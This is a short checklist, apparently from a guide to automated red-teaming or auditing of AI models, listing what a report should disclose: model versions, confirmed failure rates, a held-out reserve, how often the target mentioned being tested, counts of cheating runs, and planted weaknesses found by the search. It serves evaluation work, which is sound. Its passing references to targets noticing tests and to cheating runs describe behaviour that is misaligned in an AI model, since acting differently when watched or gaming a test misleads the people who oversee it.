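- the versions of the target, generator and scorer, the target's instructions and tools, and the source of the seeds;
- the discovered failure rate before and after confirmation, and who or what did the confirming;
- the size of the reserve, how the tester drew it, and its results separately from the rest;
- the realism win rate, with the judge and the real conversations used, and how often the target mentioned a test, including in conversations that the auditor rolled back;
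- how many transcripts people read, what the automated reviewer got wrong, and how the result changes if cheating runs count differently;
- how many weaknesses the tester planted, how it planted and verified them, and how many the search found;
- for any claimed failure rate in use, the operating distribution behind it and the random sample or importance weights that produced it.
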